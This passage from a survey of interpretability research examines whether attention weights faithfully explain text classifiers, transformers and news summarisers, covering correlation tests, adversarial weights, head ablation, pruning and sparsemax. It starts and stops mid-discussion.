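Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that preserved the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these records are strong evidence of the disease, so the prediction falls when the model stops attending to them. For records without diabetes, the search easily found very different weights that preserved the prediction.

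### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing only whether the weights rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Each dataset had five or ten classes and contained either reviews or questions sorted by topic.

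In the models described in most detail, the final attention layer assigns weights to sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always shifted the model's output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the class the model chose. This is not necessarily evidence against attention as an explanation, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify its topic.

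Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one at a time, from largest to smallest, until the decision changed. They compared this order with a random order and a gradient-based one, which ranks weights by how much a small increase in each would raise the probability of the chosen class. If another order changes the decision after fewer removals, the largest attention weights did not identify the smallest set of hidden states that the decision depended on.

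Removing weights in attention order usually changed a model's decision sooner than removing them in random order, but later than removing them in gradient order. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Some models with a single attention layer over all the words kept their decision until most of the weights had been removed, even in texts of hundreds of words.

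Part of the gap arises because an attention weight has no sign. Suppose that a classifier predicts a positive review when the weighted sum of these invented scores is above zero:

| Word | Attention weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| superb | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| plot | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

The total is 0.5, so the prediction is positive. Removing "long", which has the largest weight, raises the total to 2.0 because the word was evidence against a positive prediction. Removing "superb" instead lowers the total to −1 and makes the prediction negative. Gradients would rank "superb" first. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better under a looser definition that counts an item as important if it pushes the model towards any class.

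The encoder mattered here too. Decisions changed sooner when each hidden state could draw only on nearby words, and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without one, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith's conclusion, that attention is a noisy guide to importance, is milder than Jain and Wallace's.

### The reply: weights belong to a model

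In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called the correlation results convincing but had two objections to the experiments with alternative weights.

One objection was that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would compute them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. The other objection was that attention may provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

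Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers with two classes.

**Uniform weights.** This test compares the original model with the same model trained with equal weights on all hidden states. If the equal-weights model performs as well as the original, the task does not require learned attention. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

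| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They dropped the two news datasets from the remaining tests, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens Jain and Wallace's most striking figures, since the correlations of 0.08 to 0.13 come from 20 Newsgroups. By this test, a heatmap of a news classifier's attention may still explain nothing, and people who display one usually have not checked whether the task needs attention.

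**Different random seeds.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model eight times from different random starting values and compared the attention weights. On SST, the weights stayed similar. On records of patients without diabetes, they varied widely between ordinary training runs, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these records less surprising. This variation is also a problem for anyone using a heatmap to learn why the model classified a record as negative, because retraining the model may produce a different heatmap.

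**Weights as a guide for a simpler model.** Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained a network that processes each word separately, and supplied the attention weights from outside. If the BiLSTM's weights identify useful words, they should help a network that has no access to context. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the BiLSTM's weights with uniform weights, weights that the simple network learned itself, and weights from an adversary, a model trained to attend to different words from the BiLSTM. The figures are again F1 scores.

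| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights were the best guide on three datasets and practically tied with the adversary's on the anemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the near tie to that dataset's large share of positive cases and the few words that indicate them. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original weights on anemia than on the other datasets.

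On the diabetes task, the adversary's weights may have been poor guides partly because the adversary was a poorer classifier, scoring 0.690 on the task itself against the original model's 0.775. The IMDB result is better evidence because the adversary there classified reviews as well as the original model, with an F1 of 0.905. Its weights still brought the simple network only to 0.700.

This test shows that the learned weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because the test measures the performance of a different network.

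**An adversary trained end to end.** The adversary answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own complaint about free-standing weights. It is a complete model that computes its attention from its own parameters and has to work on every text. They trained it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b),$$

where *a* is the adversary and *b* is the original model. The first term rewards similar predictions. The second rewards different attention, measured by KL divergence, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts.

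On each of the four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary whose attention had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) above 0.4 from the original model's, and whose F1 was within 0.01 of the original's. On IMDB, the adversary had an F1 of 0.906 and an average JSD of 0.405. Predictions usually differed more as the attention moved further from the original, and at any given distance they differed more than in Jain and Wallace's search. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", that search had put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several.

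The objection about free-standing weights therefore undermines Jain and Wallace's method, but only part of their conclusion. Their search exaggerated how easily a model could attend elsewhere, but Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. Unlike the search, however, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary is a different model from the original. Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, so the adversary's heatmap cannot be used to refute an explanation of the original.

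Shuffling the attention weights avoids both problems if it is used only to show that a prediction did not depend on their original arrangement. Shuffling leaves the original model's hidden states and final layer unchanged. If the prediction stays the same under most rearrangements, the claim holds whether or not the model could have computed those rearrangements.

### Must an explanation be the only one?

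Jain and Wallace argued that "was" and "waste" cannot both be responsible for the same negative score. They admitted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but thought a model should then highlight all of them. They allowed that others might accept a sufficient explanation even if it is incomplete.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what people want from an explanation. Under some definitions, an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, so a second explanation does not make the first false. Under others, it has to show how the model gets from its input to its output. They agreed that it is reasonable to require a unique explanation in that case, because if a model can produce the same prediction with several very different sets of attention weights, the weights do not show how it reached that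 prediction.

Requiring an explanation to be unique is too strict as a general rule, because a text can contain redundant evidence. If a review contains both "terrible acting" and "a dreadful script", either phrase may be enough for the classifier to label it negative. One heatmap could highlight the first phrase and another the second, and both would point to real evidence.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) distinguishes harmless alternative attention distributions from more worrying ones. Any text has infinitely many alternatives, and many are harmless because they only move weight among relevant words. The more worrying ones put high weights on irrelevant words and leave the classification unchanged. Moving weight from "waste" to "was" in a film review is an example, because "was" carries no information about the film's quality. A BiLSTM can still give the same classification because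 its hidden state at "was" may also encode the sentiment of the surrounding sentence.

The objection about uniqueness therefore refutes the general claim that an explanation is worthless if alternatives exist, but it does not justify heatmaps that highlight irrelevant words. The same 2020 paper cites Cynthia Rudin's stricter view that if even a small fraction of a model's explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the rest. Another reason for caution is that developers can train models whose attention misleads people about what the models rely on, as Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed.

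### Dependence on the task

Most of the disputed experiments used a single text as input. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) also tested translation and tasks with two input texts. They made the attention weights uniform either throughout training and use or only after ordinary training. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points or, for translation, the change in BLEU points.

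| Task | Learned weights | Uniform throughout | Uniform after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| bAbI questions that need one fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 |
| Multi30k translation, English and German | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

The column for uniform weights throughout shows whether the task can be done without learned attention, while the column for uniform weights after training shows how much a particular model has come to depend on it. The IMDB model lost eight times as much when the weights were made uniform only after training, so a model may use attention for a task that can be done without it.

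Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how the models compute their attention weights. In a single-text classifier, a word's attention score depends only on its own hidden state and a vector that is the same for every text. They compare this to a gate that lets through more of some hidden states than others, and conclude that such weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. When a model takes two texts, the score also depends on the other text, such as the question.

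The comparison with a gate does not support the conclusion about single texts, because a reader could learn a lot about the prediction from a gate that passed "dreadful" and blocked every other word.

The large losses on two-text tasks also have a simpler cause, which is that making the attention weights uniform cuts off the second text. In the models that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states, so the second text can affect the result only through the weights. With uniform weights, accuracy on SNLI fell to 33.9%, about what random guessing among three answers would give. This proves that attention was necessary in these models, but as a consequence of their architecture.

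Even when a model needs its learned attention weights, they may not agree with other measures of word importance. Uniform weights are very damaging in question answering, yet the correlations Jain and Wallace found there were among their lowest, at 0.17 to 0.30 on the three bAbI tasks and 0.20 on questions about CNN articles.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. For each of two tasks, the raters saw 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones.

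| | IMDB, original | IMDB, shuffled | bAbI, original | bAbI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters found the weights meaningful | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction was correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

The original heatmaps looked sensible on both tasks, but the model needed the attention weights they showed to get the answer right only on bAbI. On IMDB, people approved of heatmaps whose weights had little effect on the outcome, a clear case of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

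*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary did not produce different attention distributions when extended to question answering and natural language inference. This suggests that alternative distributions are harder to find in other tasks than in two-class classification, though one failed search does not prove that none exist.

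### The same tests on transformers

A transformer has many heads and layers, so researchers have had to adapt these tests. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) redirected attention in four language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head before the softmax. The largest constant raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%.

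The predictions of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did not significantly improve. OPT-1.3B improved a little at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got worse, although Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the change was modest and they confirmed it only for tokens five positions apart. An average over all heads can also hide a few heads whose weights matter a lot.

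*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes the faithfulness of attention weights as still debated and avoids relying on it. The paper replaces attention heads with symbolic programs and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

Other researchers have trained models without learned attention, as in the uniform-weights test. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) froze the attention layers' parameters at random starting values. This made little difference to classifiers trained from scratch, except on Pathfinder, a task about tracing paths in an image.

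In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) replaced the attention in a Llama-type model with a random matrix that stayed the same for every input, and trained the rest of the model. This model classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for the standard model. A heatmap of its attention would be identical for every review, so it could not explain why the model classified one as positive and another as negative.

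The same model failed when it had to look up a value that appeared earlier in its input, with 11.2% accuracy against 100%, and it was also worse at predicting ordinary text. Transformers therefore repeat the pattern in Vashishth and colleagues' results, since they can classify sentiment without attention that responds to the input but cannot retrieve values without it. Like the results with uniform weights, this shows what a task requires, not what an ordinary model does when it can use learned attention.

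In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested models that had already learned to use attention. In BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, they replaced each head's attention weights with that head's average over many texts. They kept the rest of the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its vectors. Across six tasks, performance fell by 8% on average. Replacing the weights in only half of the heads usually made little difference.

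The averages kept some of what the heads did, such as attending to neighbouring words or special tokens, but removed whatever was specific to the text, which is what people usually hope to see in a heatmap. The losses varied across tasks. For the base version of RoBERTa, accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 0.91 to 0.87, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Models that initially performed better lost more, so the 8% may understate how much the stronger models depend on attention. Hassid and colleagues trained the classifier after replacing the attention weights, so it could partly compensate for the change.

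In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues repeated the correlation test on DistilBERT. They used rollout to combine the attention weights across heads and layers, and compared the result with five attribution methods. Kendall's tau was between 0.05 and 0.27, lower than most of Jain and Wallace's figures.

But the attribution methods also disagreed with one another. Correlations between LIME and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, ranged from 0.11 to 0.29. The highest correlation between LIME and DeepLIFT, which compares a model's activations with those for a reference input, was 0.15. Only closely related methods agreed moderately well. Neely and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention, because no method has been shown to be a suitable standard.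 This objection is weaker for the original BiLSTM results, because gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention in that study. Neely and colleagues recommend asking people whether explanations match their intuition, but that would measure how plausible the explanations seem, not whether they accurately describe the model.

Shuffling attention weights affects transformers differently from recurrent classifiers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT, layer after layer, performance fell substantially even on single texts. In a BiLSTM classifier, shuffling changes one weighted sum just before the prediction, whereas in BERT it disrupts the exchange of information between words, and each later layer then works on the altered vectors. The drop in performance shows that BERT's predictions depend on its attention weights, but not that the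 words with the largest weights are responsible for a prediction.

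## What attention heads in a news summariser attend to

Unlike a text classifier, which makes one prediction per text, a summariser makes a new prediction for every word it writes, and each prediction can draw on any part of the source. Extractive summarisers copy sentences from the source, while abstractive summarisers write new ones. Attention is harder to interpret in abstractive summarisation because a summary word often doesn't correspond to any single word in the source.

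In translation, a person can check a heatmap against a correct alignment. But if a summary says that a football club "faces punishment", the phrase may condense a tribunal ruling, a stadium closure and an official statement, so there is no correct alignment to check against. *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (2024) treats finding the source sentences behind a summary as a separate research problem and offers a benchmark for it. The contrast with translation also holds for newer decoder-only models, in which *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes "source heads" that focus on source-language words and help align the two languages.

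CNN/Daily Mail, the usual dataset for news summarisation, pairs about 300,000 articles with highlights written by people. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that models trained on it mostly copied stretches of the article with minor cuts. Many words in these summaries therefore have an identifiable source in the article, and results from this dataset may not carry over to summaries that paraphrase more.

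### The 2019 summarisers and their ROUGE scores

In 2019, one group of researchers published two studies of the same kind of summariser, an exploratory one by ter Hoeve and colleagues and an extended one by Baan and colleagues. The model, a CopyTransformer, has four encoder and four decoder layers, with eight heads in each. The researchers analysed the 32 encoder self-attention heads and the 32 cross-attention heads. They left out decoder self-attention, partly because the text it covers grows with every word the model writes. One cross-attention head in the top layer also serves as a copy head, which learns to copy words directly from the article into the summary.

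Articles averaged 781 tokens and summaries averaged 56. The researchers cut each article to 400 words, so the model's input left out about half of a typical article. They compared two copies of the model that differed only in the random seed.

They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a family of metrics that measure overlap with a human-written summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both summaries. Suppose the human summary is "police arrest two men in Rome" and the model writes "two men held in Rome". The summaries share four words, which are four of the model's five (precision 0.80) and four of the human summary's six (recall 0.67). ROUGE-1 is usually the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 0.73 here, or 73 on a scale of 100.

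ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is true. If the human and model summaries both have 56 words, one wrong place name lowers ROUGE-1 by less than two points, no more than a harmless synonym would.

### Three measures of what a head attends to

Both studies began with heatmaps of the total attention each article word received while the model wrote the whole summary. Some heads seemed to favour places, people, organisations or punctuation. The researchers then applied three measures to 1,000 articles to check whether these patterns held beyond a few examples.

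**Part-of-speech divergence** compares a head's attention with the make-up of the article. A program first labels every word as a noun, verb, punctuation mark and so on, using 12 categories. The researchers then compared the share of attention that each category received with its share of the words. In this invented example, the head favours nouns:

| | Noun | Verb | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the article's words (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
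| Share of the head's attention (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the head from the article is

$$\sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t} = 0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.19 .$$

The scores are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. A head that matched the article's proportions exactly would score 0, and one that attended only to nouns would score 1.20. Neither paper specifies which distribution comes first in the formula, but in this example the reverse order also gives about 0.19.

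**Entity share** is the proportion of a head's attention that falls on named entities (the names of people, places, organisations and other things such as events). About a tenth of the words in the articles are part of such names. Ter Hoeve and colleagues also tried measuring the divergence between kinds of entity, but found it misleading because a head can score highly while hardly attending to names.

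**Relative position** is how often a head's largest weight falls on a neighbouring token. In encoder self-attention, a neighbour is the token just before or after the current one. In cross-attention, the current token belongs to the summary, so the researchers counted how often the largest weight fell on an article word that matched the word being written or one next to it. The measure ignores the size of the weight, so a head that gives a neighbour 0.2 and spreads the rest thinly counts the same as one that gives it 0.99.

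### Position heads, entity heads and the "location head"

The position patterns were the clearest. Baan and colleagues found six heads whose largest weight fell on a neighbouring token at least 80% of the time. In a 400-token article, a randomly placed largest weight would fall on a neighbour about 0.5% of the time. At least five cross-attention heads followed the words of the summary in the same way at least 70% of the time.

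Baan and colleagues suggest that relative position may be the most important specialisation for summarisation, or simply the easiest to learn. They suggest it may be the most important partly because the position scores are much higher than the others, but the three measures use different scales, so comparing the scores is weak evidence of importance.

The preference for names was weaker. Baan and colleagues report that some heads gave named entities about 0.3 of their attention, three times the base rate. The highest share in ter Hoeve and colleagues' tables is 0.27. The typical cross-attention head in the same model gave names 0.15, and 27 of the 32 heads exceeded the base rate. Those 27 all specialise in names to some degree, if specialising means giving a kind of token more attention than its frequency predicts.

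The highest part-of-speech divergence, 0.42, belonged to a head that gave 43% of its attention to punctuation. Heads in BERT that attend heavily to punctuation often add little to the model's vectors, because the value vectors for punctuation are short. Neither 2019 study measured value vectors, so the head that looked most specialised in grammar may have been largely inactive.

The best-known head in the two studies is the "location head", which highlighted place names in an article about the nuclear agreement with Iran, although nobody had trained it to find them. Ter Hoeve and colleagues identify it as the head with the highest entity share, 0.27. In their table, however, 47% of this head's attention to names went to organisations, more than to any other kind of name. None of the 64 cross-attention heads in the two models gave place names the largest share of that attention.

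The published figures do not establish that this was a location head, though the label could still be partly right. The table does not correct for how often each kind of name occurs, and news articles mention many people and organisations, so the head may have given places more attention than their frequency predicts. The tagger's categories can also overlap, since the clubs Roma and Napoli, which a specialised head highlighted in a football article, share their names with cities.

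Other articles raise the same doubt. Ter Hoeve and colleagues show that a head that had seemed to favour names did not do so in a report about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong. They found no interpretable pattern in a specialised head's attention on an article about attacks on migrants in South Africa. In a story about a lion that got its head stuck in a feeding barrel, an attention head that usually favoured names highlighted the word "lion", which is not a named entity but is the story's main character. Perhaps the head attended to an article's main subject, which in news is often a name. The three measures cannot distinguish this from a preference for names.

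Averaging over 1,000 articles meant that the researchers no longer relied on striking examples, which is one problem with heatmaps. The averages show where the heads attended in news of this kind, but not which article words a head attended to when the model wrote a particular summary word, because the part-of-speech and entity measures add up attention over the whole summary. They also don't show that the summary depended on a given attention pattern. When Baan and colleagues switched off the heads one at a time, removing the location head made no significant difference to ROUGE-1.

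### Another seed, other heads

The two copies of the model had nearly the same ROUGE scores, but their most specialised cross-attention heads differed.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| ROUGE-2 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.0 | 36.3 |
| Highest part-of-speech divergence | 0.42 (mostly punctuation) | 0.24 (mostly nouns) |
| Second highest | 0.25 (mostly nouns) | 0.22 (mostly verbs) |
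| Highest entity shares | 0.27, 0.26, 0.23 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.21 |

Here "mostly" means that the category received the largest share of the head's attention. Both models had a similar number of position heads, and both had heads that favoured names. Baan and colleagues found no location head in the second model, but it had two heads that gave verbs more attention than any other category.

The models had similar average ROUGE scores, but Baan and colleagues found that their scores on the same article differed by eight points on average across 1,000 articles. For ROUGE-1, that would be four or five matching words in a 56-word summary. They suggest that the models have different strengths, which may partly explain why their heads differ. For example, one model might include locations more reliably, while the other writes more grammatically.

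This explanation is untested, because the researchers did not check whether the model with the location head did better on articles in which places matter. Two models can also choose different sentences from the same article for many reasons, and one choice will then score higher against the human summary. The difference between the seeds is better evidence for the narrower claim that a model can summarise about as well without a location head. A description of the heads in one trained model may not apply to another, even one with the same design and training data.

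Two models are too few to show which patterns recur. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-like models up to 50 times each with different random seeds. They compared heads' attention weights on the same texts and matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another copy of the model. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 (identical patterns) in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth.

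Similarity also fell sharply as the texts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. If the trend continues, heads may differ even more on 400-word articles, though Bali and colleagues did not test texts that long. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that add to it. This may help explain how two summarisers can perform equally well with different heads, since models can divide similar work among their heads in different ways.

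Position heads seem to be more universal. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, a family of decoder-only models. At around 1,000 training steps, all of them developed heads that attend to the previous token, but the location of these heads in the network varied. Trott argues that such heads are likely to recur because they are simple and directly useful for predicting the next token. This would also explain why both summarisers learned position heads but only one learned the location head.

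### Copying and wider context in later summarisers

After 2019, researchers turned to BART and PEGASUS, larger encoder-decoder models pretrained on general text and then trained on summaries. Xu and colleagues summed the cross-attention across all heads and layers, and discarded the 5% of article tokens that most persistently received attention. When the model predicted its next word with high confidence, its attention was concentrated on a few tokens, mainly occurrences in the article of the word it had just written and the word it was about to write.

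The model appears to use the previous word to find its place in the article and then copy the word that comes next. If so, the 2019 position heads in cross-attention may have been part of this copying process. However, Xu and colleagues caution that the concentrated attention probably doesn't cause the model's confidence.

BART's layers seem to differ in how closely their attention matches the word being written. In *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) recorded which article word had the largest weight in each head for each word that BART wrote. In the top layers, it was often the word that BART was about to copy, while in the bottom layers it was more often a word that appeared in the human summary but that BART was not writing at that moment.

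The bottom layers also often attended to the first token of the article, which Cao and Wang interpret as gathering context. The first token may instead have been an attention sink, a token that receives a large weight but contributes little to the output. Their measure cannot distinguish these explanations because it records only where the largest weight falls, not the value vector at that token.

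A similar problem affects *Cross-Lingual Abstractive Summarization with Limited Parallel Resources* (2021), which describes a model that writes a summary in one language and then in another. The researchers used visualisations to class 28 of its 48 cross-attention heads as "summarisation heads", because these attended to important parts of the article during both summaries. They called the other 20 "translation heads" and reported that these focused on "nothing" during the second summary. Softmax attention weights always sum to one, so the attention of these heads must have been spread thinly or concentrated on a sink token.

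A summariser's combined attention is spread across most of the article. Manakul and Gales (2021), in *Sparsity and Sentence Structure in Encoder-Decoder Attention of Summarization Systems*, ranked the article's sentences by the attention they received at each step as BART wrote a summary. The top five received about half of the attention, and it took 25 sentences to reach 90%. CNN/Daily Mail articles average about 30 sentences.

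BART needs less of the article than this spread suggests. Its summaries were almost as good when it could attend to only the top five sentences at each step. Manakul and Gales suggest that much of the remaining attention falls on tokens such as full stops, which occur in every sentence and have short vectors.

### Decoder-only models

A decoder-only model has no cross-attention to examine separately, and its heads have strong attention sinks. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B had a sink when tested on 2,048-token passages from four novels. Apart from the sinks, nearly half of the heads attended mainly to distant text, and most of the others to nearby text.

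The census shows why the 2019 measures need adjusting for such models, although it did not involve summarisation. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a start token, at most 0.1 can go to names, even if they receive far more than the other words. Researchers would have to exclude the sink before calculating the entity share, and also report how much attention was left.

Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on CNN/Daily Mail. After fine-tuning, 62% of its heads focused their attention on fewer tokens, and one head in layer 5 attended to the sentences that open paragraphs. This would be useful for summarising news, where paragraphs often start with the main point. However, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 was only 18.6, less than half that of the 2019 summarisers, so the heads of a good summariser may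 attend to different things. Mishra also notes that larger models may behave differently.

Another measure compares how much of a head's attention goes to the source with how much goes to the text the model has already written. *Lookback Lens* (2024) uses this ratio, calculated for each head, to train a classifier that detects statements the source does not support. In the paper's own tests on question answering and summarisation, this classifier did slightly better than one based on the model's internal vectors.

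*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) found the classifier much less reliable. It had the lowest scores of the methods compared, mostly predicted that the text was supported, and seemed to perform poorly on long inputs such as articles to summarise. A high ratio also shows only that a head attends to the source, and the head may be attending to the wrong passage.

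In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention goes to the right passage in much longer texts. They had the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 summarise four complete novels. For each summary sentence, they averaged the attention each chapter received and compared it with the chapters the sentence described, which another language model had identified. They averaged over only eight layers because the others use linear attention, which does not map cleanly onto positions in the text.

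In 63% of cases, the chapter that received the most attention was one that the summary sentence described. With two prompts, the figures were 86% and 95% for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, but 25% and 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. The correlation between a chapter's share of attention and how much the summary covered it was 0.32.

The mismatch may arise partly because the model does not need the text for everything it writes. These novels are old and probably appear in its training data, and the models in the study could write summaries from just a title and an author's name, though less accurate ones. If a sentence about chapter 12 comes partly from memory, low attention to that chapter would not be an error in the heatmap.

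## What happens when heads are removed, made sparse or redirected

Measuring where a head attends does not show whether the model depends on that head. Researchers have tested this by switching heads off, training models to work with fewer of them and changing what they attend to. The results seem contradictory at first. The 2019 news summariser performed almost as well with any one of its heads removed, while larger models can no longer find facts in long texts when a few dozen chosen heads are switched off.

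### Removing one head at a time

Baan and colleagues closed the gate on one head at a time and tested whether the model's average ROUGE-1 score on 1,000 articles differed from the intact model's. Only removing the copy head made a statistically significant difference. Removing the location head or any of the heads that attended to neighbouring words did not.

They concluded that heads "do not affect model performance", even when the heads seem to perform a task people can interpret. They considered this a strong reason for caution about using attention for transparency in summarisation.

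### Pruning with learned gates

Ablation tests a trained model as it stands, whereas pruning lets the model adapt to the loss of its heads. Baan and colleagues used a method that Voita and colleagues had developed for translation models. They replaced the on-off gates with gates that can take any value from 0 to 1, and let further training set those values by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w^*_t) + \lambda L_C .$$

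The first term is the usual training loss for a summary of *T* words, which is low when the model gives each correct word $w^*_t$ a high probability. $L_C$ approximates the number of open gates, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. If a head reduces the first term by less than this penalty, training tends to close its gate.

During training, each gate takes random values, with some probability of being exactly zero. $L_C$ is the sum of the probabilities that the gates are not zero, which changes smoothly. It replaces a plain count of open gates, because a count changes in whole-number steps and has no gradient to train on.

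With $\lambda$ at 3, training closed 34 of the 64 gates, 20 in the encoder and 14 in cross-attention. ROUGE-1 was 38.67, compared with 38.76 for the original model. With $\lambda$ at 1, training closed only two gates and ROUGE-1 rose to 39.12, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged overfitting.

The 30 heads that remained included all the position heads, which made up almost half of them, but not the location head. When Baan and colleagues then switched off the remaining heads one at a time, six made a significant difference, and most of those six were strong position heads. This is better evidence that position matters for summarisation than the original model's high position scores, because it measures an effect on the summaries.

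However, the model's parameters changed as its gates closed, so the pruned model differs from the original, whose heatmaps were described. Other heads may have taken over the location head's function. Pruning shows that a summariser can learn to do without such a head, but not that the original model didn't use it.

### Making attention sparse

Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so even a specialised head spreads much of its attention over tokens outside its specialisation. Sparsemax is an alternative that can make weights exactly zero. It finds the weights closest to the raw scores that are non-negative and sum to 1. In practice, this means subtracting the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replacing negative results with zero:

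$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ set so that } \sum_i p_i = 1 .$$

For three tokens with the invented scores below, the threshold is 0.6:

| Token | Score | Softmax weight | Score minus 0.6 | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| police | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.17 | −0.4 | 0 |

An attention weight of zero is easier to interpret than a small one, because a token with zero weight contributes nothing to that head's output, however large its value vector is.

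Baan and colleagues first used sparsemax only in the encoder, where 97% of the attention weights became zero. Each position could then draw on about 12 tokens of a 400-token article, but ROUGE-1 hardly changed, at 38.73. When they used sparsemax in every head, the scores fell by about half. The copy head, in the top layer of the decoder, caused the drop, so they kept softmax in that layer.

| Model | Encoder heads removed | Cross-attention heads removed | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
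|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0 | 0 | 38.76 | 17.13 | 36.00 |
| Softmax, pruned | 20 | 14 | 38.67 | 16.66 | 36.06 |
| Sparsemax | 0 | 0 | 38.51 | 16.87 | 35.66 |
| Sparsemax, pruned | 22 | 21 | 38.45 | 16.63 | 35.39 |

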